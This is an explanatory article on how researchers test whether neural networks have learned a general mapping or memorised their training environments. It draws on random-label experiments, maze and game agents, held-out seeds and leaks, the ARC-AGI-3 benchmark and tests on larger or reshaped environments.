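# Testing whether a neural network has learned a mapping or memorised its training environments

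## What it means to learn a mapping and to memorise cases

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers by showing the network many cases and correcting its errors. In much of robotics, game playing and engineering, the cases are environments, such as a maze to cross, a room, a game level, a scene in front of a robot arm, or a block of material under load. After training, the network often scores very well on the environments it trained on. It may have learned how the right answer depends on the environment, in which case it should also cope with new environments, or it may have stored the answers. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the network in new environments, and researchers have devised several kinds of test to find out which explanation holds.

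### Environments, generators and mappings

An *environment* is one complete case that the network receives, such as a single maze with its walls, start and goal. Researchers usually produce environments with a *generator*, a procedure that creates them at random under certain settings. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From random patterns to nanophotonic structures*, used one to create microscopic structures for training a network that predicts how light passes through them. Their generator computes a smooth random landscape over a small grid and divides it at height zero into solid material and air. One setting controls how fine the pattern is, and it varies at random between two fixed limits. They paired each of 5,001 patterns with 140 values for the electrical properties of the material, which gave 700,140 environments. The settings are part of the generator because changing the limits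 would change the population of structures it produces.

A *mapping* is the rule that takes any environment in a stated range to its correct answer. Saying that a network learned the mapping means little without that range, because a rule can be right for empty rooms and wrong for furnished ones.

*Memorisation* means getting a training case right only because that case was in the training set. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a language model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before, so a right answer to a training question does not prove memorisation. To test for memorisation, researchers can estimate, for each case, whether the model would still have answered correctly if that case had been left out of training.

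There are two kinds of task. In the first, the network controls an agent. It receives the maze or the camera image, picks a move, receives the result and picks again, and researchers score the whole attempt by the reward it earned or by whether the robot picked up the cup. In the second, the network outputs a field, a value for every point of the environment at once. Fourel, Devianne and colleagues (2026), in *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials*, predict the strain, or local deformation, in blocks of concrete with randomly placed stones, on grids of up to 256 points a side. Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, predict the airflow around wing sections. Researchers can usually check a predicted field at every point against an *exact solver*,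 a conventional program that computes the correct field for any environment, though slowly. Agents are harder to score because several routes may be equally good, and one early mistake can take the agent to places it never visited in training.

### Why a perfect training score fits both explanations

The network starts with random parameters, receives a training environment and produces an answer. The training procedure measures how far the answer is from the correct one. (For agents, a reward often takes the place of the correct answer.) It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next environment. After enough passes, the error on the training environments may reach zero. The procedure measures only this error, not whether the network has learned a rule, and a table of stored answers would have zero error on the training cases, as would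 the true mapping.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that, for any finite set of data, there are always models that fit the data perfectly but disagree on cases outside it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a related effect within a single network, known as "grokking", in which the network reaches zero training error and then, after much more training, suddenly improves on unseen cases. The usual interpretation is that the network has shifted from memorising to generalising, though its training score does not show the change.

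Real networks can memorise large training sets, so a perfect training score does not in practice show that a network has learned a rule. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. The new labels carried no information about the pictures, so there was no rule to find, but the network still fitted them all. They repeated the experiment with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

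| Photographs and labels | Score on training images | Score on unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Guessing is right about 10% of the time with ten classes and 0.1% of the time with a thousand, so the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on unseen images. Yet training them took only a modest factor longer than training with true labels, and on CIFAR-10 the same training settings worked. Networks also fitted labels attached to pictures of pure noise, and started to do so sooner than with randomly labelled photographs, perhaps because two noise pictures differ more from each other than two photographs of cats do.

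Zhang and colleagues also proved that small networks are enough for this. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any assignment of outputs to n inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000 colour pictures in their experiment, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, that comes to 102,352 weights. The network in the CIFAR-10 rows above had about 1.65 million parameters.

These results are now a decade old, and researchers have since used random data to measure how much networks can store. Morris and colleagues trained language models on random strings and estimated that such models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a lower figure, about 0.78 bits per parameter, for another family of networks trained on random labels. Storing fifty thousand random choices among ten classes takes roughly 166,000 bits. The image network has a different design,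 but if even the lower figure applied to it, it could store well over a million bits.

The experiment shows that a perfect training score is not evidence of either a rule or memorisation. A network that had only stored its 50,000 photographs could not have correctly classified 85.75% of new ones. A network can also learn a rule and memorise cases at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a share of the labels, the network fitted every label, including the false ones, and still did better than chance on new images until nearly all the labels were random. This fits badly with the old view, described in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026), that "generalization begins where memorization ends".

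### Two numbers that go beyond the training score

The usual remedy is to keep some environments back. The *generalisation gap* is the score on training environments minus the score on unseen ones. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, write it for agents, and in slightly simplified notation it reads

gap = (1/N) · Σ R(training environment i) − (1/M) · Σ R(unseen environment j),

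where R is the total reward that the agent collects in one attempt, N is the number of training environments and M the number of unseen ones. Their environments come from simulators, in which all chance stems from a seed, a starting number for the random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same environment, so they separate training from testing by keeping two lists of seeds.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the gap is 14.25 percentage points with true labels and 90.22 with random ones, although the training scores are identical. Agents behave similarly. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) found that agents trained on 10 mazes and agents trained on 10,000 all reached the best possible training reward, but their rewards in unseen mazes differed widely. The agents could also memorise mazes with randomly assigned rewards.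 The gap needs to be read alongside the scores, since a network that fails everywhere has a gap of zero.

A small gap can also mislead if the unseen environments closely resemble the training ones. A *lookup baseline* helps to check for this. For each new environment, it finds the most similar training environment and returns the stored answer unchanged. If a network does no better than this baseline, its score is no evidence that it has done more than memorise.

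Two recent comparisons reached opposite results. In one, Kim and colleagues took five new structures, searched all 560,113 training environments for the closest match to each, and used its stored light field as the prediction. The error was between 22% and 77%, compared with 1.3% to 4.2% for the network. But the search was a weak baseline because it matched structures by their average point-by-point difference in material properties. For one pattern in a material of value 10, it returned a training pattern of value 2.1, which an engineer would not consider similar. Kim and colleagues also note that the comparison doesn't show how well a blend of several stored fields would do.

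He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, studied a robot arm that learned to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations. Its controller was a diffusion policy, a network that produces a sequence of movements by removing random noise step by step. When they placed the cup between two trained positions, the arm replayed one of the demonstrations almost exactly, rather than making a movement somewhere between the trained ones, as one would expect. It still did so when they replaced one of its two camera views with a picture of a cat or a dog. They then built a lookup table that used a learned measure of similarity between images. In familiar conditions, the table matched the network's 100% success rate with less than a hundredth of the memory. A cruder lookup that compared raw pixels succeeded 63.3% of the time.

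The baseline's strength seems to depend heavily on the similarity measure, and beating a weak baseline proves little. He and colleagues used only small sets of demonstrations and expect that much larger sets may produce real generalisation over movements.

### Four predictors for one room

A toy problem shows how uncertain it can be whether a network has learned a mapping or memorised cases, even when every training answer is right. A room has m by n cells, with a door at the corner cell (0,0). The task is to give the fewest steps a person at cell (x, y) needs to reach the door, moving one cell at a time along rows and columns. The answers for all cells form a field. An agent that always steps to a neighbouring cell with a lower number walks a shortest route, so the example serves both families of task.

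Suppose that the generator produces only square, empty rooms of various sizes, and that the training set contains some of them. Here are four predictors:

1. A stored table, which holds the correct number for every cell of every training room and has no entry for any other room.
2. An area-scaled rule, √(mn) · (x/m + y/n), which expresses the position as fractions of the two sides and multiplies their sum by the square root of the area.
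3. The count x + y.
4. A true shortest-path search, which starts at the door, marks the free cells next to it 1, the unmarked free cells next to those 2, and so on until it reaches (x, y).

All four predictors make no errors on the training rooms. In a square room n equals m, so the area-scaled rule becomes m · (x + y)/m, which is x + y. The search returns the same number because no obstacles block the path. For cell (3,4) in a 10 by 10 training room, each predictor returns 7.

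A network that has reached zero training error might be doing any of these four things, or something no one has yet described. More training on the same rooms would not show which, because all four give the same outputs there. Only tests in other rooms can distinguish them, and researchers disagree about which rooms to use and how much a good or bad score should count as evidence for or against the network having learned the mapping.

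## The case for testing on unseen environments of the same kind

The simplest unseen environment to test on is a new one from the generator that made the training environments. In a *same-generator test*, researchers split the generator's output into two sets with no environment in common, train the network on one set and score it on the other.

The stored table from the toy problem has no answer for a new room, so a good score on new rooms rules it out without anyone having to look inside the network or guess how it might have stored its answers. A bad score is hard to blame on a change of task, because the new rooms have the same range of sizes and the same kinds of walls as the training rooms. If the test rooms are a random sample of what the generator produces, their average score also estimates how well the network will do on all the generator's other rooms, which is all that many users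 need to know.

### Ten mazes or ten thousand

The maze study by Zhang and colleagues demonstrates the test in a simple setting. An agent moves through a square grid that holds five objects. Two add a point each, two subtract a point each, and the fifth, a key worth 0.1, ends the attempt. The agent loses 0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall, and a full point if it has not taken the key after 200 steps. The best possible total is 2.1, and an agent that moves at random scores below zero on average. The game has three versions: an empty 9 by 9 room, a 13 by 13 room with eight single blocks, and a 13 by 13 room with long walls that form tunnels.

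The training and test mazes came from two separate lists of seeds. During training, four copies of the agent played training mazes at the same time and sent corrections to a shared set of parameters. A fifth copy, the test worker, kept fetching the latest parameters but played only test mazes and sent no corrections. Zhang and colleagues could therefore follow the training and test scores throughout training without letting the test mazes influence the parameters.

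The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes. In a control, they reversed the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes with a probability of one half. Each maze kept the same reversals whenever it came up again, so an agent could memorise them, but they followed no pattern that would help it in another maze. The test mazes kept their normal rewards. The table gives the average total reward of the three best agents in the empty room. All three used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image.

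| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, unseen | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the training score is perfect in every row, while the unseen score ranges from worse than useless to perfect. One agent trained on ten tunnel mazes picked up a nearby object in an unseen maze, then spent the rest of its 200 steps stuck in a corner, repeatedly walking into walls.

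In the control, the same kind of network stored the rewards of 1,000 random mazes almost perfectly. The agents trained on 1,000 normal mazes therefore had room to memorise them, but still learned something that worked in new ones. If they had done well only because their networks were too small to memorise so many mazes, the result might not have applied to larger networks. The control also confirms that the test detects memorisation when it is known to be present, since an agent with random rewards had nothing else to learn about which objects to collect.

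The design of the network also mattered. Fully connected networks, which aren't built to treat a diamond the same way in every cell, also reached 2.1 on training sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 normal mazes. On unseen mazes they scored −0.6, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.9, each lower than the convolutional networks' score. Convolutional filters apply what they learn in one place everywhere else, which suits this game because an object has the same value wherever it lies.

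### Why disturbing the training levels is not enough

For years, researchers scored game-playing agents on the same games they had trained on, and tried to guard against memorisation by adding randomness. They wanted to defeat programs like Brute, which searches for a good sequence of button presses and replays it without looking at the screen. This works very well in a game without randomness, and at one point Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games, but it fails as soon as something small changes. Two common ways to add randomness are *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of its new one, and *random starts*, where the agent begins somewhere else in a familiar level.

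Zhang and colleagues tested whether these disturbances also expose neural networks that have overfitted, meaning that they do well on training levels and badly on unseen ones, and found that they mostly do not. In the empty room, agents that failed on unseen mazes kept high scores on their training mazes under sticky actions, random starts or both. Sticky actions were an especially weak test. One agent trained on ten mazes still collected the full reward in a training maze when the game replaced its choice with its previous one 99% of the time. The agent's position hardly changes between steps, so a choice that suited the last position usually suits the current one. When a repeated action did push the agent off its route, it walked back. Zhang and colleagues describe what it had learned as a "soft" lookup table, one that tolerates small deviations.

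Random starts are a larger disturbance, and in the tunnel mazes they revealed memorisation in the agent trained on ten levels. When it started in an unfamiliar corner of a maze that it otherwise solved, it stayed trapped there until time ran out. But random starts missed a different kind of memorisation. An agent trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards found its way from new starting points without trouble. It had learned a rule for getting around mazes but had memorised which objects gave rewards in each one. The researchers picked these runs as examples, though the average scores point the same way. Testing on held-out mazes revealed memorisation in both agents, and nobody had to foresee what form it would take.

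### How many environments it takes

Ten thousand mazes were enough in this game, but the number needed varies greatly from task to task. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and on RandomMazes, in which the agent must find a goal while seeing only the 9 by 9 block of cells around it. The scores below are out of 100. The CoinRun scores are for the better of two network designs, and the RandomMazes scores are for that same design with memory added.

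| Game | Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| CoinRun | 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| CoinRun | 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| RandomMazes | 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| RandomMazes | 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| RandomMazes | 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

In the mazes, Cobbe and colleagues still found a sizeable gap with 20,000 training levels, and it closed only at about 128,000. They suspect that part of the difficulty is that the agent has to remember where it has been. The network's design also had a large effect. On 4,000 CoinRun levels, a simpler network scored 90.2 in training and 78.4 on unseen levels, a gap of almost 12 points, compared with less than two for the better network.

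Some tasks need only a handful of training environments. The 2018 study of simulated control tasks by Zhang and colleagues at McGill University and Facebook (a different group from the maze study's) found that a robot arm throwing a ball into a box generalised to new box positions after training on only five seeds. When they added four more boxes and specified which one was the target, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 100 seeds. The number of training environments needed seems to depend on how much the generator varies them.

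In a harder variant of CoinRun, agents seem to shift from memorising to generalising as the number of training levels grows. With 100 training levels, agents scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on unseen ones. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4 and the unseen score rose to 8.9, and with 409,600 both were 15.2. Plausibly, 1,600 levels were too many to memorise well but too few for agents to learn the game from. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the later rise in the training score to the greater variety of a larger set, which gives an agent more levels from which to learn skills that help with the others.

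Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, report a similar pattern for NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that builds a new dungeon for every attempt. They tested agents on 100 held-out seeds, and the gap between training and test scores was narrow with about 1,000 or more training seeds. They conclude that so much variation makes memorisation infeasible, but that goes further than the evidence. A narrow gap means that the agent does about as well in new dungeons as in old ones, and the maze agents memorised 1,000 random mazes without difficulty, although a NetHack dungeon contains far more to memorise. A gap can also be narrow because both scores are low, and these agents played poorly. Even with a new dungeon in every training attempt, the best type of character averaged 748 points, while human games that end in victory score from the low hundreds of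 thousands upwards.

### Where the generator ends

Closing the gap between training and unseen environments is a good sign for environments from the same generator, but users may have other kinds. In the toy problem, every room is square and empty, so a same-generator test rules out only the stored table, and the other three predictors all pass. CoinRun has the same weakness because the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that just runs right can pass.

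Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, tested agents trained on generated levels both on new levels from the same generator and on levels made by people. They used simple versions of arcade games, each with five human-made levels, and wrote a level generator for each game. In a game modelled on Zelda, an agent trained on one human-made level scored 7.0 of a possible 8 there, but did worse on three of the other four than an agent pressing buttons at random. Agents that trained on a newly generated level in every attempt did much better on unseen generated levels, scoring 4.4 of a possible 6.9 after the longest training. On the five human-made levels, the same agents averaged only about 1.4, where the maximum is between 8 and 10.

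The result was starker in a version of Frogger, where the player crosses roads and rivers. The best agents won 57% of unseen generated levels at the highest difficulty and none of the human-made ones. Justesen and colleagues call this overfitting "on a higher level", because the agents overfit to the range of levels the generator produces instead of to single levels. One human-made level begins with a river in the starting row, which their generator never produces, but it is less clear why the agents failed on the other four. In a third game, Solarfox, agents trained on hard generated levels did about as well on human-made levels as on generated ones, so a generator can cover what people would design by hand.

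Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game in which an agent climbs a tower of randomly generated floors, separates the two kinds of new environment most cleanly. Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacle Tower*, built it for this purpose and defined two tests. For "weak generalization", the agent trains on 100 seeds and then climbs towers from new seeds. For "strong generalization", the new towers also have a visual theme, with its own textures and shapes, that the agent did not see in training. Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020), in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, trained agents on towers of ten floors in three themes and withheld two other themes.

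| Towers | Average floor reached |
|---|---|
| Training seeds, training themes | about 8.7 |
| New seeds, training themes | about 6 |
| New seeds, first new theme | 1.15 |
| New seeds, second new theme | 0.93 |

A same-generator test would have shown the drop from 8.7 to 6 but not the drop to 1. Themes changed only the appearance of the floors, not the kind of layout or the puzzles. People also find new themes harder. In the trial by Juliani and colleagues, players who had practised for five minutes averaged 15.6 floors in new towers with familiar themes and 9.3 with an unfamiliar one. There were only fifteen players, so the size of that drop is uncertain, but they kept more than half of their performance, while the agents trained by Pleines and colleagues kept less than a fifth.

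Relying on same-generator tests is reasonable as long as people can list in advance what will vary. The test measures performance over a stated range, and the visual theme was a setting of the generator like any other, so anyone who expects to need five themes should train and test on five. But robots and game players regularly meet things that nobody listed.

### Leaks between training and test environments

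Even within the generator's range, the score on unseen environments is only reliable if the training and test environments are properly separated. The simplest failure is a seed that appears in both the training and test lists. This hardly matters when there are many possible seeds. CoinRun has about 4.3 billion (2^32), and when Cobbe and colleagues put no limit on the number of levels, their agent trained on about two million. A random test level therefore had roughly a 1 in 2,100 chance of having appeared in training, which is far too small to affect the average score noticeably.

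Different seeds can also produce the same environment. RandomMazes makes mazes with sides from 3 to 25, so about one in 23 has the smallest size. If the side counts open cells, there are only 192 possible mazes without loops on a 3 by 3 grid, and a training set of 16,000 would contain about 700 mazes of that size. Most of the smallest test mazes would then repeat a layout from training, perhaps with the goal in another cell. Larger mazes hardly ever repeat, so the effect on the average score is small. Because repeats raise the score on unseen mazes, the true gap between training and unseen scores would be slightly wider than the reported one. If a generator made only small mazes, repeats could hide the gap completely.

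Near-duplicates are harder to count. Two mazes may differ only by one block in a corner that no sensible route passes through, so a route memorised for the first also works in the second. A square layout can also appear in eight versions through rotation and mirroring. Whether a mirrored maze counts as new depends on how the network was trained. Researchers often add mirrored copies to a training set, and the mirror image of a training level is then not new to the network. Pleines and colleagues list mirroring among the methods that entrants used in a contest on Obstacle Tower. A safe procedure is to group all versions of a layout before splitting the data, then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. A lookup baseline can then check for any remaining near-duplicates.

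The last leak comes from researchers choosing which network to publish. If a team trains twenty networks, scores them all on the same test levels and publishes the best, part of the winner's lead is luck with those levels, and the published score is too high even though no network trained on them. Zhang and colleagues also ran twenty training jobs for each setting in their maze study, but they ranked the agents by training score, so the test mazes played no part in the choice.

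### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the best-known current test on unseen environments, goes further in addressing these worries than any of the game studies. Of its 135 puzzle games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to score commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private and used for a competition. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, but no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out the rules by playing. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them solved all its levels without having seen it before.

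People designed these games one by one, so there is no generator in the sense used here, and the private games are deliberately unlike the public ones. The Foundation's reason is a direct objection to same-generator tests. Its earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, had hidden test sets that resembled the public examples. A developer could ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. Almost any hidden puzzle would then closely resemble one in the training set. The Foundation believes that this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a run where Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code, in which 3 stands for green, although its instructions didn't mention the code. That is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles, but weaker evidence that its answers depended on training puzzles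 that closely resembled the hidden ones.

To keep the new games distinct, the designers also compared the programs that would solve them. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is one of the few working definitions of a near-duplicate based on a game's rules rather than its appearance.

At the launch in March 2026, the most capable general-purpose models of the day barely solved any of it. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, at 0.50%, and the models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10%. The scoring is strict, since a player who needs twice as many actions as a good human player gets only a quarter of the credit for a level. But a player who matches the good human player on just the easy first level of a five-level game still scores 6.7%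 for that game, so these models were failing almost everywhere.

This changed within months. By July the best verified score had reached 7.78%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% under others (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100%, but only under those other conditions (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

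The two conditions differ in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. With the same games and model parameters, the second harness raises the score by 37 points at the best settings, and from 17.5% to 98.0% for GPT-6 Astra on low reasoning effort. OpenAI had noticed the effect earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the same two changes tripled the scores of GPT-5.6, which solved all six levels of a game where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. A model that is capable of solving an unseen game can therefore score low because of the way researchers connected it to the game.

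A harness can also leak information about the environments it was built on. Researchers hired by the Foundation built harnesses around three public games, and one of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with their own harness, but they ran a second model on every game where the first scored below 80 and kept the higher score. This selects on the test environments and can only raise the result. ARC Prize (2026) notes that one competition entrant found results on the public games to be an unreliable guide to the score on the hidden ones.

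The results on hidden games are much harder to explain by stored answers. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and that it wrote down each game's objects and rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan. It seems to have worked out the rules during play. Semi-private games carry a small risk of leaking because they pass through the companies' servers. The fully private games stay within the competition, where entries run offline. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on them. Training on similar games, which the competition does not rule out, may explain part of that score, but the team's system cannot have stored the private games themselves.

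## The case for changing size and aspect ratio

Three of the four toy predictors pass a same-generator test, so an obvious next step is to change the size of the room. Many rules do not depend on size. For example, the number of steps to a door depends on where a person can walk, and the same search finds it in a room of a hundred cells or a million. A network that has learned this search should therefore still work in rooms larger than any it trained on, while one that relies on something specific to the training sizes should fail.

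Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) built the maze experiments in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* on this argument. They wanted networks that learn a method, as a person who can solve small mazes can solve a large one by taking more time. A network that carries over to larger environments also saves a lot of computing, because small environments take less work to generate and to solve exactly.

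The argument is weaker where changing the size also changes the problem. A jet of cool air that crosses a short room may sink before it reaches the far wall of a long one, and examples from short rooms may not contain enough information to predict that.

### A larger room and a longer one

Suppose the largest training room in the toy problem is 10 by 10 cells and the test room is 20 by 20. The stored table has no answer for the test room. The area-scaled rule gives √400 · (x/20 + y/20), which equals x + y, so it is exact in every cell. At the far corner, cell (19,19), it gives 38, as do the count x + y and the search. Doubling the side length therefore rules out only the table, which a same-generator test would also rule out.

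A room 20 cells long and 5 wide has 100 cells, as many as the 10 by 10 training room, so only its shape is new. In this room, the area-scaled rule becomes 10 · (x/20 + y/5), or x/2 + 2y, which gives half the correct number along the long wall and double along the short one.

| Cell in the 20 by 5 room | Correct number of steps | Area-scaled rule |
|---|---|---|
| (18,0) | 18 | 9 |
| (0,4) | 4 | 8 |
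| (8,4) | 12 | 12 |

In general, the rule multiplies x by √(n/m) and y by √(m/n). Both factors equal 1 in any square room, so a researcher could find the mistake by testing a single oblong room but not by testing larger square ones.

In the last row of the table, the two errors cancel wherever x is twice y, so a test that checks only a few cells could miss them. Scoring an agent by its route would miss them everywhere, because in an empty room any step that lowers x or y lies on a shortest route and also lowers x/2 + 2y. An agent that follows the wrong field therefore still walks a shortest route to the door, and only a comparison with the exact solver's field shows that the numbers are wrong.

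The count x + y and the true search agree in every empty rectangle, so no change of size or shape can separate them.

### How a network can accept a new size

Some networks cannot be tested this way. A fully connected layer has separate weights for each input cell, so a network built for 100 cells cannot accept 101.

Convolutional layers avoid the problem because they apply the same small filters, often 3 by 3 cells, at every position, however large the input is. A network made only of such layers produces one output per cell and runs on any size unchanged. But a 3 by 3 filter reaches only one cell in each direction, so information from the goal of a maze travels one cell per layer, and a fixed number of layers limits how far it can travel. The *recurrent* networks used for mazes apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can repeat it more often on a larger maze without new parameters.

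Other designs keep the input at a fixed size. Some place every environment on a canvas big enough for the largest and fill the rest with zeros, so they cannot take an environment that is larger than the canvas. Others stretch a fixed grid over each environment and give the network the coordinates of every grid point, usually *normalised* (divided by the greatest length allowed).

How the room is represented affects which mistakes a network is likely to make. On a stretched grid, a point's position is already a fraction of the room's length and width, which is most of what the area-scaled rule needs. A purely convolutional network would have to infer the side lengths from the edges of the image. Changing the aspect ratio is therefore probably most important for networks that use a stretched grid.

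### Planning on larger maps

Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018), in *Value Propagation Networks*, found a real counterpart to the area-scaled rule. It is a way of representing obstacles that is correct on small maps and wrong on large ones. In their task, an agent crosses a square grid to a goal and fails if it hits an obstacle. The network gives each cell a value, then repeatedly spreads high values outwards from the goal. The agent always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

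Such a network can learn to avoid obstacles either by stopping values from passing through them or by letting values pass with a penalty. Suppose that each step carries a penalty of 1 and entering an obstacle carries a penalty of 30. On a small map where no detour takes more than 25 extra steps, going round always has the lower total penalty, so both methods give the same routes. On a larger map where a detour takes 50 extra steps, going through the obstacle has the lower total penalty, so an agent using the second method walks into it. Training on small maps therefore doesn't favour either method.

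Nardelli and colleagues removed the choice by designing a version, Max-Propagation, that spreads only positive rewards. In slightly simplified notation, its repeated step is

v(cell) ← max( v(cell), r + p · (v(best neighbour) − r) ),

where r is the reward the network assigns to the cell and p, between 0 and 1, is the share of value that passes through it. If the goal has value 1 and open cells have r = 0 and p = 0.9, a cell next to the goal gets 0.9, the next one 0.81, and so on. The only way to block a cell is to set p close to 0, and that works on a map of any size.

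The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over five training runs. The other two designs build on Value Iteration Networks.

| Network | 16 by 16 | 32 by 32 | 64 by 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Iteration Network | 63.6% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Value Propagation | 94.4% | 68.8% | 53.2% |
| Max-Propagation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The training maps were apparently 32 by 32, so only the last column tests a larger size. The older network's 4.0% in that column is poor evidence about the effect of size, because it had hardly learned the task at 32 by 32 either. Max-Propagation did no worse when the map doubled in width. In a second set of experiments, with moving obstacles and opponents, it was trained on 8 by 8 maps and still worked on 32 by 32 ones.

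However, Nardelli and colleagues supplied much of the rule themselves. The repeated step has no adjustable parameters, and the network learns only which r and p to assign to each cell. Its perfect score shows that it learned to recognise goals and obstacles, but is much weaker evidence about whether a network can learn to plan from examples.

### Mazes that need more steps

The recurrent maze solvers have less built in. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave their networks a picture of a maze with the start and goal marked, and trained them to label every pixel as on or off the shortest path, without giving them a search procedure. They trained the networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13 by 13, counting an answer as correct only if every pixel was right.

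Schwarzschild and colleagues compared recurrent networks with *feed-forward* networks, which had the same number of layers but separate parameters for each layer. Both scored above 97% on new 9 by 9 mazes. On 13 by 13 mazes, 44-layer recurrent networks solved 29.7% and 44-layer feed-forward networks solved 22.5%. Recurrent networks trained with 20 repetitions of their block solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70% when run for five extra repetitions. The extra repetitions didn't change the parameters, so testing with only 20 would have understated what these networks could do.

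Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that such networks often reach the right answer and then lose it if they keep running, a problem they call "overthinking". They made two changes to address this. With *recall*, the network receives the original maze again at every repetition, so it always has the problem available. With *progressive training*, the network often starts from a partial solution, produced after a random number of repetitions, and has to improve it. This discourages behaviour tied to a particular repetition, such as an operation performed only on the fifth repetition.

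All the training mazes were 9 by 9. For the larger sizes, the table shows the share of mazes solved at the best number of repetitions.

| Network | New 9 by 9 mazes | 13 by 13 | 59 by 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 99.9% | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 100% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Recurrent with recall | 99.9% | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Recurrent with recall and progressive training | 99.7% | 99.9% | 97.3% |

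This is probably the clearest case for changing the size. The four networks show no meaningful difference on a same-generator test, where the best one, if anything, comes last. Mazes of 13 by 13 separate the first two networks from the others, but separating the last two takes mazes of 59 by 59. The best networks trained with at most 30 repetitions and needed almost a thousand for the 59 by 59 mazes. One of them solved an 801 by 801 maze after 20,000 repetitions.

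A network that succeeds at one larger size may still fail at an even larger one. In a side experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for taking too long, and these networks solved 93.8% of 33 by 33 mazes but no 59 by 59 mazes. A researcher who had tested nothing larger than 33 by 33 would have concluded that the networks had learned a method for mazes of any size.

Bansal and colleagues also ran networks for 50 repetitions on one maze, then replaced their internal state with the state from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the original maze in at least 97% of cases, while those without recall never did. When the researchers moved the goal two steps closer after the network had finished, it corrected the path within a few repetitions. This looks much more like a procedure that keeps checking its answer against the maze than like retrieval of a stored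 answer, although a later re-test of these solvers on mazes with a different layout makes this less certain.

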